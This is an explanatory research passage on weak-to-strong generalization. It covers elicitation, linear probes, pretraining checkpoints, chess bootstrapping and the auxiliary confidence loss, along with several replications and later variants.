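Several of the theoretical results assume a student that starts with knowledge suited to the task. Burns and colleagues hoped that large language models do too, so that weak labels are only needed to identify which of the student's existing concepts the task requires. Researchers call this elicitation. It should be easiest when the concept is highly salient, meaning that the model's internal representations already express it readily.

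Selecting a concept takes much less information than learning one. Suppose a student can already sort reviews by sentiment, by length and by type of product, and receives 100 sentiment labels that are 70% accurate. Sorting by sentiment will match about 70 of the labels. Sorting by something unrelated will match 50, give or take 5, so even these poor labels single out sentiment. But a student that can also predict what its supervisor would say may learn to do that instead, because those predictions would match all 100 labels.

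Without labels, a model can't identify which concept someone has in mind. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the word "sun" and always counts as the better one. Llama 70B, a large open-weight model, had to judge which poem was better without labeled examples and did no better than random guessing. The model can surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in its existing criteria for a good poem favors poems that mention it.

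A different, more salient concept can also interfere. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added distracting features to grade-school math problems and tested methods that use either no labels or labels for easy questions only. A feature related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. For most methods, a punctuation feature lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a grammatical tense feature by less than 2. The paper hypothesizes that sycophancy is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

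### Prompting the student instead of training it

If a large model already knows how to do a task, a good prompt might be enough to get it to do so. Burns and colleagues tested this without changing the model's weights, using seven of the language datasets, three of them from the ETHICS collection. In the zero-shot version, the prompt described the task and asked for a 1 or a 0. The five-shot version added five examples with correct labels.

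Both kinds of prompting worked poorly at most model sizes but much better for the largest models. On many tasks, five-shot prompting of these models rivaled finetuning them on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model to judge whether an answer about a news article is correct, so the largest models must already have had most of the necessary ability.

The team then replaced the five correct labels in the prompt with weak ones. A supervisor that is 70% accurate gets all five right only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the students' accuracy fell. But the largest students still did about as well with prompting as with naive finetuning, or better, while smaller students did worse. Somerstep and colleagues rely on the same ability when they put weakly labeled examples in a strong model's prompt to produce better labels.

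Five labels are also too few for a student to learn much about its supervisor's error patterns. This may be why prompting worked so well for the largest students, although Burns and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

### Linear probes before and after finetuning

Another way to look for existing knowledge is to train a linear probe on the model's internal state. If a probe can do the task well, the model must already represent the answer in a simple form. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of the strong model and averaged the results over a subset of the language datasets:

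| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuning the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

The base model's probe falls 10 points short of full finetuning, so the model doesn't represent most of the tasks in a completely linear way. Finetuning on weak labels before fitting the probe closed 6 of those 10 points, even though many of the labels were wrong. This combination also clearly beat naive finetuning alone, so a student trained on weak labels can give wrong answers while its final layer contains the information needed for better ones.

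Burns and colleagues compared this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) that a model finetuned on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the intended concept well. They suggested first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then looking for a simple probe that picks it out. Their probe needed correct labels for that second step, so the 78% measures what information is available, not what a weak supervisor could get.

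The probe result has more than one possible explanation. The base model might represent the concept just as clearly in an earlier layer, in which case finetuning only carried it forward to the layer the probe uses. Exposure to the task's format might also have helped, regardless of the labels. Finetuning a model on random labels before training the probe would separate the effect of the format from that of the weak labels.

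Elicitation explains only part of what a student learns. Goel and colleagues found that students correctly answered 59% of the training questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, and 56% of those that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. So they learned about as much from the supervisor as from their own latent knowledge. On test questions, students answered 42% of the first kind correctly and 72% of the second. The knowledge that carries over to new questions is mostly what the large model could have learned from correct labels.

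### When the effect appears during pretraining

If students rely on knowledge from pretraining, a model with little pretraining should make a poor student. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points during pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The supervisors were versions of the same models with about one billion parameters.

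The researchers tested reward modeling on two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each dataset provided 4,000 comparisons with correct labels, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing. Every student made one pass over its weak labels, and the researchers repeated the runs on both datasets with five random seeds.

Students built from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints essentially failed to beat their supervisor. As pretraining continued, accuracy rose past the supervisor's, then leveled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar for both models and both datasets. Yao and colleagues call it a phase transition, which suggests a sudden jump, but they also describe the improvement as progressive. An early checkpoint might do badly even when trained on correct labels, so its poor results don't necessarily mean it failed to learn from weak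 labels.

Yao and colleagues also proved a theorem about why pretraining might be necessary. In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in the input, *v*\*, and the student is also a direction, *w*. Both have length 1. Pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using any labels. This method can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the student uses the weak labels at this step only to choose whichever of the two fits them better.

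A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. With *d* dimensions, its overlap with *v*\* is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. The task has no linear or quadratic trend for the student to follow from there. When the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*, even a model trained on correct labels makes no progress in the limit of large *d*.

Pretraining helps if it puts the student close enough to *v*\*, inside a region where the overlap is at least τ. The theorem states that after *T* training steps, the student's expected squared distance from *v*\* is at most

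(1 − *r*)^*T* · *D*₀ + [1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*] · *D*_∞

plus a term that vanishes as *d* grows. Here *D*₀ = 2 − 2τ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and *r* is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. The bound starts at *D*₀ and moves toward a lower value:

*D*_∞ = 7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The first part is noise from training, which shrinks toward zero with the step size δ (*G* limits the size of the gradients). The second part depends on the supervisor, and smaller steps can't remove it. The constant μ measures how strongly correct labels would move the student toward *v*\*, and φ limits how far the weak labels can distort that movement. With φ/μ = 0.04, for example, the bound can't fall below 0.0032.

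The theorem applies only to students that start very close to *v*\*. For three example functions, the region it guarantees extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from *v*\*, depending on the function. Simulations suggested that the real region could extend to about 50°. In one simulation, the supervisor was 60° from *v*\*. Students that started 26° or 46° away beat it, and one that started 84° away did not. The students that beat the supervisor were therefore already closer to *v*\* than it was before they saw any weak labels. In another simulation, however, a student that started out worse than its supervisor overtook it when the step size was right.

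The theorem bounds the student's error but doesn't directly compare it with the supervisor's. Pretraining a language model is also much more complicated than finding one direction. Yao and colleagues claim that language models need pretraining to beat their supervisors, but they accept that students can do so without it in some theoretical settings, such as the random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues.

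They also found some support for the idea of salience. Over the first 50 checkpoints, students tended to be more accurate when a linear probe on the same checkpoint was more accurate. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for. Evaluation loss is a standard measure of how well a checkpoint predicts text.

| | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
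|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe is the better predictor in three of the four cases. But almost any ability that improves early in pretraining would correlate with student accuracy over the same checkpoints. Yao and colleagues also describe their students as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, although elsewhere they call the training finetuning. If the model was frozen, each student was a linear probe trained on weak labels, and we should expect its accuracy to follow that of a probe trained on correct labels.

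Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations to errors in the weak labels, but some of the fluctuation could come from the pretraining checkpoints themselves. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch repeatedly between matching shallow patterns and generalizing, even after trillions of tokens, although larger models and longer pretraining make generalization more frequent. The last checkpoint may therefore not make the best student.

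### Tasks the student may have seen before

The evidence from prompting and probes has a serious weakness because the students' pretraining text may have included examples of people doing the test tasks. Burns and colleagues called this problem pretraining leakage. They thought it highly likely, for example, that the text contained simple science questions like those in SciQ in some form.

Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage probably helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting works especially well on the kinds of text to which a model assigns high probability. If they are right, the strong five-shot results are weaker evidence about future models than the finetuning results are.

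They addressed the leakage problem with the image experiment described earlier, in which AlexNet supervised linear probes on two networks that had learned from unlabeled images. These networks had never seen an example of the task, and nobody could have prompted them to do it.

The probes were trained on 40,000 images and tested on another 10,000. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, so about 17,000 of the training labels would have been wrong, yet both students were more accurate than AlexNet. A student can therefore gain from weak labels even when its pretraining contained no labeled examples of the task.

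The experiment gives less support to the size trend seen on language tasks. The student built on the larger network was more accurate but had the lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher. This resembles the chess results more than the language results. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, though, and these two also differed in architecture and in how long their probes trained (20 passes for the smaller network, 5 for the larger). The experiment also doesn't show that weak labels can draw out abilities that no human has, since people can recognize the objects in these photographs.

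### Chess students that did worse than untrained models

Chess is a useful test of the elicitation account because the models were pretrained on a lot of chess, including move lists from games between players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues presented the puzzles in the same format, so a base model could try a puzzle without any finetuning by continuing the list.

This zero-shot baseline improved with model size. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same base model did without training. PGR doesn't show this loss because it compares students with their supervisors, not with their own starting points. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 25%, and the ceiling model 70%. PGR is 0.1, a small success. But if the base model could already solve 35%, training on the weak labels lowered its score by 10 percentage points.

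In these cases, training on the weak labels suppressed an ability the model already had. Moniri and Hassani describe a similar risk in their nonlinear model, where too much training on the supervisor's labels can make a student forget the hard skill it learned in pretraining. The chess students made five passes over the weak labels, which was plenty of training for this kind of forgetting to be possible.

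Wrong labels are only one possible cause of the lag in chess. Burns and colleagues also finetuned models on correct moves from easy puzzles only, with difficulty cutoffs between 800 and 1300. These models beat the zero-shot baseline across the full test set and often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, however, they did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

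A weak supervisor probably gets most of its correct moves from the easier puzzles. If so, its correct labels teach the student mainly about easy puzzles, and many of its labels on hard puzzles are wrong. This seems to be less of a problem in language tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained large models only on questions that smaller models consistently got right, the large models often did well on the full test set, although including harder questions generally helped.

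The move-list format may matter too. A puzzle written as a list of moves looks like the record of an ordinary game, and nothing in the list indicates that the next move should be the best one rather than a typical one. In a more recent chess experiment, *Trust Functions* (2026) gives Qwen3 models a list of the pieces and their squares instead. This doesn't look like a game record, so a model can't treat the puzzle as a game to continue.

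### Smaller steps between supervisor and student

Chess students did reasonably well when they were not much larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, which replaces one large jump in size with several small ones. The weak supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on. The idea comes from earlier proposals for aligning superhuman AI, in which people would align a slightly superhuman model and then use it to help align a smarter one.

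They used two intermediate sizes between the supervisor and the final student, with a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and each small step recovers 40% of the gap between the current supervisor and the next model's ceiling:

| Model | Ceiling | Accuracy after training on the previous model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate model | 35% | 26.0% |
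| Second intermediate model | 50% | 35.6% |
| Final student | 65% | 47.4% |

If a direct jump from the supervisor to the final student had a PGR of only 0.1, the student would reach 24.5%. Bootstrapping nearly doubles that percentage, and the final PGR against the original supervisor is about 0.61. This exceeds 0.4 because each model trains on better labels than the one before it.

These numbers are invented, but the real experiment showed the same pattern. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size under bootstrapping, while it flattened out under naive finetuning.

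In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues thought this made sense because PGR didn't fall as the gap widened in those settings, so small steps had no special advantage. But that can't fully explain the reward modeling result, because the gains from several steps would add up even if PGR were the same at each one. For example, with a supervisor at 62%, ceilings at about 64.7%, 67.3% and 70%, and a PGR of 0.1 at every step, the final student would reach 63.5%, compared with 62.8% in a single step. Its overall PGR would be 0.19.

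The team may have missed a gain of 0.7 points in a preliminary experiment, or an intermediate student may be a worse supervisor than its accuracy suggests. Some of the intermediate student's mistakes come from the previous supervisor, and since one pretrained model has already learned them, the next student may learn them too. Comparing an intermediate student with an equally accurate supervisor trained on correct labels would test this.

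### Reading the replies without the preferences

If low salience hurts reward modeling, making the task more salient should help. Earlier work had done this without labels: finetuning a language model on the text of online reviews gave it a clear internal representation of sentiment. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with the ChatGPT comparison data, which they called generative finetuning.

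The team first finetuned the strong base model to predict the text of every reply, good or bad, without showing it which replies people had preferred. They then trained the student on weak preference labels as usual. PGR improved both in the main version of the experiment, where only the student got the extra finetuning, and in a second version where the supervisor got it too.

Generative finetuning also improves the ceiling model, which is trained on correct preferences, so comparing the finetuned student with the old ceiling would exaggerate the student's success. For example, suppose the supervisor picks the preferred reply 62% of the time, and generative finetuning raises the student from 62.8% to 64.3% and the ceiling from 70% to 71%. PGR is then 0.26 with the new ceiling but 0.29 with the old one. Burns and colleagues used the new ceiling and still found that PGR rose by about 10 to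 20 percentage points.

Combining generative finetuning with stopping each student at its true peak raised PGR on reward modeling to about 30–40%, which would put it in the same range as the naive results on language and chess. Finding that peak requires correct labels. Generative finetuning alone doesn't require them, but it raises accuracy by at most about 1.2 to 2.4 points because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is so narrow.

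Some of the gain may come from leakage. The training text didn't directly reveal which replies people preferred, because it included even the ones they ranked worst. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so a student that learns to predict them may pick up what a good reply looks like from authors more capable than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggested that future work rule this out by collecting replies only from weaker models.

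The extra step could also help simply by making the base model more familiar with assistant conversations, which it hasn't been specifically trained on. That might improve its judgments in general without making human preferences more salient. Finetuning on other assistant conversations, with none of the comparison data, would show how much familiarity contributes.

### Possible reasons for the gap between tasks

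Burns and colleagues listed two open questions: why results differed between language tasks and reward modeling, and how to define salience. The differences in label type and early stopping described earlier explain little of the difference in results, although hard labels and repeated passes over the data may have held back the chess students.

Noise in human preferences is a tempting explanation for the poor reward-modeling results. People often disagree about which reply is better, and Burns and colleagues didn't measure how much they disagreed. But random noise in the test labels would not lower PGR. Suppose a share ε of the test labels is flipped at random, and a model agrees with the unflipped labels a share *a* of the time. Its measured accuracy is

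*a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*a*

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the test labels multiplies the difference in accuracy between any two models by 1 − 2ε. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, so it cancels out. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, true accuracies of 74%, 75.6% and 90% for the supervisor, student and ceiling turn into 62%, 62.8% and 70%, and PGR is 0.1 either way. Such noise could explain why the gap in reward modeling is so narrow, and it makes PGR harder to measure, but it can't explain why students recover so little of the gap. Noise in the training labels could affect PGR, because it can change what the supervisor and the ceiling model learn.

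Predictable quirks in human preferences could leave the student further below the ceiling. If raters favored replies that began by restating the question, a ceiling model would learn this rule from thousands of correct labels. A student could know what a helpful reply is and still have no reason to expect the rule, just as Llama 70B had no reason to prefer poems about the sun. It could learn the rule only from its supervisor's labels, and a small supervisor might have learned it badly. Elicitation couldn't recover the rule because the student never learned it in pretraining.

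Chess may have a similar problem. Finetuning on 50,000 correct puzzle moves can teach a model things about puzzles that it didn't learn from ordinary games, which would raise the ceiling above what the base model could achieve with what it already knew. On many of the language tasks, though, the largest models came close to their ceilings with only five labeled examples, so they already had most of the ability those ceilings measured.

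This explanation fits the results, but Burns and colleagues tested few-shot prompting only on language tasks. An easy check would be to try it on chess and reward modeling, with correct labels in the prompt. If a large model given a few labeled comparisons came close to its reward-modeling ceiling, it would already have the knowledge, and the weak labels would be failing to bring it out. If it fell far short, students might need correct labels to learn much of what they are missing.

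## What the auxiliary confidence loss changes

Naive finetuning penalizes a student model for correcting its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues designed the auxiliary confidence loss to reduce this penalty by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. This method produced the best results on language tasks in their 2023 study.

### A target that mixes two answers

For a yes-or-no question, the loss is

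L = (1 − α) · CE(*f*, *f_w*) + α · CE(*f*, *f̂*)

Here *f* is the student's current probability of "yes", *f_w* is the weak label, and *f̂* is the student's "hardened" answer, which is 1 if *f* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. CE(*f*, *q*) is the cross-entropy between the prediction *f* and the target *q*. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts, and α = 0 gives naive finetuning.

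Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so averaging the two losses is the same as averaging the two targets:

L = CE(*f*, (1 − α) · *f_w* + α · *f̂*)

The confidence loss therefore amounts to ordinary training on edited labels. The edits can change during training, because *f̂* follows the student's current answer.

The weight on the confidence loss also changes, rising steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At the start, the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels, which can teach it the task before its own answers begin to influence training.

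### When student and supervisor disagree

Suppose the weak label is 0.30 and the student gives 0.60. If the threshold is below 0.60, the student's answer hardens to "yes". The target then depends on α:

| α | Target if the student's answer hardens to "yes" | Target if it hardens to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

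The naive target of 0.30 pulls the student down from 0.60. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pushes the student up. The break-even point is the α at which the target equals the student's current probability:

α = (*f* − *f_w*) / (1 − *f_w*) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

For the largest students, α passes 0.43 about 11% of the way through training. Until then, the weak label pulls the student toward "no". If the student is still at 0.60 at that point, training starts to push it toward "yes".

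With α = 0.75, if the student answers "yes", the target probability of "yes" is at least 0.75, even if the supervisor assigns it a probability of 0. The weak label for that question can no longer reverse the student's answer by itself, although training on other questions still can.

The auxiliary confidence loss has the same effect whether the student is right or wrong. If the student leans towards "yes" but the supervisor's answer of "no" is correct, the loss turns the student's hesitant mistake into a confident one.

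Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so the student is right in most disagreements only if it is already more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its student corrects 120 of the supervisor's mistakes but gets 70 of the other questions wrong. The confidence loss protects all 190 of the student's differing answers, most of which are improvements. If the student had instead corrected 70 and gotten 120 wrong, most of the protected answers would be mistakes.

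Protecting a student's existing answers can preserve its lead over its supervisor but not extend it. Any further gain has to come from generalization. For example, a student that commits to its reading of obvious sarcasm might become better at recognizing subtle sarcasm. Burns and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that self-training, which means training a model on its own answers, can reduce a supervisor's bias.

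A student's harmful departures from its weak supervisor can be hard to detect. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines strong models that become confidently wrong in their weak supervisors' blind spots. It tests four training pipelines on two preference datasets and suggests using the variance of the strong model's confidence scores as an early warning. The confidence loss might make this warning less useful because it makes a student more confident in its departures, whether good or bad.

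### Making half of each batch positive

Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fell above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest probabilities harden to "yes" and the other 16 to "no". A student's prediction of 0.60, which favors "yes", can therefore harden to "no" if more than half of the batch scores higher. With α = 0.75 and a weak label of 0.30, its target would then be 0.075.

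Balancing sets the threshold so that half of each batch is hardened to "no", which keeps the student from satisfying the confidence term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. With a fixed threshold, such a student would always match its own hardened answers.

The rule also gives the student information found in neither the weak labels nor its pretraining, namely that half of the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues knew this because they had balanced the datasets. They found that balancing had little or no effect for most model pairs and datasets but helped significantly in a few. For unbalanced data, they recommended estimating the proportions from the supervisor's predictions.

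Balancing introduces a small error, because only about 14% of random batches of 32 from a balanced dataset contain exactly 16 positives. In an average batch, the rule would harden about two of a perfect student's 32 answers to the wrong label.

This method is practical only for classification with few classes. With 1,000 classes, most would not appear in a batch of 32, so a quota for each class would make no sense. In chess, the student writes out a move, and nobody knows in advance how often each move is best.

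The confidence loss combines self-training, knowledge of the class balance and a push toward the answers that the student's pretraining already favors. Burns and colleagues reported a separate effect only for class balance. EleutherAI's relabeling experiment suggests that self-training isn't enough by itself, since fresh students trained on an earlier student's answers did not consistently improve. The confidence loss may work better because it acts while the student is still learning, whereas the earlier student had finished training on the weak labels and may already have learned some of their errors.

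### Results in the 2023 study

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 85%, this increase would raise the student's score from about 66% to about 80%. On many datasets, students recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

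Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. On some datasets, the loss also gave little benefit, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse even as ceiling models, which are trained on correct labels. Small students and students close in size to their supervisors may have gained little because a student only slightly better than its supervisor has few correct disagreements for the loss to preserve. Where larger ceiling models did worse, a larger student's own predictions may also be less likely to be correct.

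The largest students had a higher maximum α and more pretraining, so size may not account for all of their extra benefit. Training students of every size with the same α would separate its effect from those of size and pretraining.

The agreement measurements support the idea behind the loss. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors significantly less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on a yes-or-no task means the student repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

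The loss also reduced overfitting. For naive students much larger than their supervisors, using correct answers instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points. With the confidence loss, it raised PGR by only about 5 points. But better-timed stopping can't account for the whole improvement, since PGR rose from 25% to nearly 80%, much more than 15 points.

These benefits depend on the student having its own answer, and they nearly disappeared when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

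### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues tried two simpler terms that push the student's probability *p* away from 0.5, the squared term −(*p* − 0.5)² and a penalty on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5. They print the entropy term with its sign reversed, which would reward uncertainty. Both terms helped in preliminary experiments with linear probes but generally did worse than the main loss when the team finetuned whole models. These losses also gave poor results on highly unbalanced data or without the balancing step.

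A likely reason is that both terms push weakly when the student is unsure. Training changes a student's log-odds, log(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and cross-entropy pushes them with a strength equal to the target minus *f*. For a student at 0.60 with a weak label of 0.30, the pushes are as follows if every version gives the weak label a weight of 0.25 and the added term a weight of 0.75:

| Added term | Push from weak label | Push from added term | Total |
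|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened own answer | −0.075 | +0.300 | +0.225 |
| Entropy penalty | −0.075 | +0.073 | −0.002 |
| Squared term | −0.075 | +0.036 | −0.039 |

Only the hardened answer moves this student toward "yes". The entropy penalty roughly cancels the effect of the weak label, and the squared term is too small to cancel it.

A third variant, the product loss, multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, "yes" gets 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 and "no" gets 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, so the target for "yes" is 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. The student still moves toward "no", but less strongly than under the naive target of 0.30. A student at 0.95 would have a target of about 0.89, so the weak label would have little effect on a student that confident.

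The product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss. A version that used the geometric mean gave no improvement, partly because its target equals the student's probability only when the student matches the weak label, just as in naive finetuning. Unlike the main loss, the product loss treats each example separately and needs no quota for the batch, so Burns and colleagues thought it might be adaptable to tasks in which the model generates text.

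### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss in its replication, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. The team used the language datasets from the 2023 study, counted SciQ with and without its supporting passages as separate datasets, and added two more, for a total of 25. The supervisor, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect on four of them, three from ETHICS and one made up of science questions, so a gain could appear only on the other 21.

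The team trained each model for three passes with low-rank adaptation and set α to 0.5 for the students. Because the hardware processed one example at a time, they set the threshold at the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions.

EleutherAI measured performance with ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks examples. If the confidence loss made a student's answers more extreme or improved its cutoff without changing the ranking, ROC AUC would not improve.

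Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets, but the evidence that the confidence loss helped was weak. It did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, though the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either of two one-sided tests. A paired t-test, which tests the average difference, gave *p* = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences and is less sensitive to extreme values, gave *p* = 0.079.

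The result looks stronger if only wins are counted, since 16 or more heads in 21 coin flips happens only about 1.3% of the time. The other tests also account for the size of each difference, and their higher *p*-values suggest that performance dropped sharply on some of the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse. The confidence loss may therefore help on most datasets without improving average performance.

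EleutherAI cautioned that its models may be too small to show the confidence loss's effect. It roughly estimated that they are comparable in size to the models for which the loss made little difference in OpenAI's 2023 experiments. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and that the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size. Many small open models train on much more text than that proportion implies. Still, the weak result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 2023 finding for much larger students.

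EleutherAI's other attempts did no better:

- An entropy penalty was not convincingly better than cross-entropy.
- Neither was a "confidence window", which trained the student only on examples where it was still unsure.
- Probes trained on Llama's internal state and the weak labels sometimes beat the student but did poorly on many datasets.
- Removing the 10% of weak labels that such a probe disagreed with most gave worse results than keeping them, and so did training the student on the probe's answers.

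The team suggested that ordinary training might already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also concluded that, because no method helped consistently, anyone relying on weak supervision needs to check the result against some more reliable answers.

### Later tests of the loss

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a larger student, Qwen-14B, on three of the original language datasets. One supervisor was the released GPT-2 and the other was Qwen-1.8B. They compared several training losses with their own selective method, which uses weak labels only where the student seems to need them. The table shows PGR:

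| Supervisor and dataset | Naive | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

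The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made almost no difference in one and hurt in one. It hurt on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 as supervisor. The naive student was only one point more accurate than its supervisor (65.9% against 64.9%), and adding the confidence loss reduced student accuracy to 62.2%. The disagreement arithmetic predicts this result when a student is barely more accurate than its supervisor.

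Unlike in the 2023 experiments, the product loss did about as well as the confidence loss overall, and clearly better in the last row. But the comparisons have no error margins, and the gap between Qwen-1.8B and the ceiling is only about 10 points, so a PGR difference of 0.15 in the lower half of the table corresponds to about 1.5 points of accuracy.

Reverse KL beat naive finetuning in all six cases, though sometimes only slightly. It comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, who argued that the ordinary loss makes a student match even the least reliable parts of its supervisor's predictions. They proposed swapping the roles of student and supervisor in the loss. The simplest version is reverse cross-entropy:

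L = −[*f* log *f_w* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *f_w*)]

Like the product loss, reverse cross-entropy makes it harder for the weak label to move a confident student. With a weak label of 0.30, naive finetuning pushes a student at 0.95 down with a strength of 0.65, while reverse cross-entropy pushes with a strength of only 0.04. For a student at 0.60, the strengths are 0.30 and 0.20, so the weak label can still move an unsure student.

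Reverse KL adds an entropy term to reverse cross-entropy, and this term keeps the loss's minimum at the weak label. Yao and colleagues found that the reversed losses did better than the ordinary ones in most settings. Reverse cross-entropy also had an advantage when they combined it with the auxiliary confidence loss from the 2023 study.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines ordinary and reverse cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence in each label, whereas the auxiliary confidence loss gives every weak label in a batch the same weight. It measures confidence as 1 − *H*/log *K*, where *H* is the entropy of the weak label and *K* is the number of classes. With two classes, a weak label of 0.5 has a confidence of 0, and one of 0.30 has a confidence of only about 0.12.

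### Choosing which weak labels to use

The selective method of Lang and colleagues replaces some weak labels completely. It sets α in the mixed target to 1 for questions the student probably knows and close to 0 for the rest. To identify the questions the student knows, the researchers had it answer questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, and trained a classifier to predict which ones the student would get right. The classifier's score is called P(IK), for "probability that I know".

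During training on the target task, questions with a P(IK) above 0.8 get the student's own answer as their label. For the others, the label combines the original weak label, with a weight of 0.9, and an average of the batch's labels, with a weight of 0.1. More similar questions count for more in that average.

The selective method had the highest PGR in all six cases, but it used correct ARC labels that the other methods lacked. A control experiment with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor gave the student the same classifier training without using the scores to choose labels. PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA, compared with 0.71, 0.41 and 0.45 for the full method. The extra correct labels therefore don't account for the whole gain.

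The classifier is less reliable on harder and less familiar tasks. After training on ARC alone, it had a ROC AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on grade-school math problems, slightly worse than chance. A classifier trained on the math problems reached only 0.69. If its scores are no better than guesses, the method will replace correct weak labels with the student's mistakes.

Another approach judges the supervisor's answers instead of the student's knowledge. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* does this without correct labels by asking the supervisor each question in several wordings, then dropping or giving less weight to answers that vary. This can catch guesses, but a mistake that the supervisor repeats in every wording would look reliable.

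*Trust Functions* instead trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal state whether its answer is correct. The network learns from a general-knowledge test with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on other multiple-choice datasets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, about 98% of the selected labels were correct, although the supervisor's average accuracy was 52.6%.

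In one comparison, a supervisor with one billion parameters and an accuracy of 43.1% trained a student with 13 billion from the same OLMo2 family:

| Training | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels the supervisor was most confident about | 75.1% |
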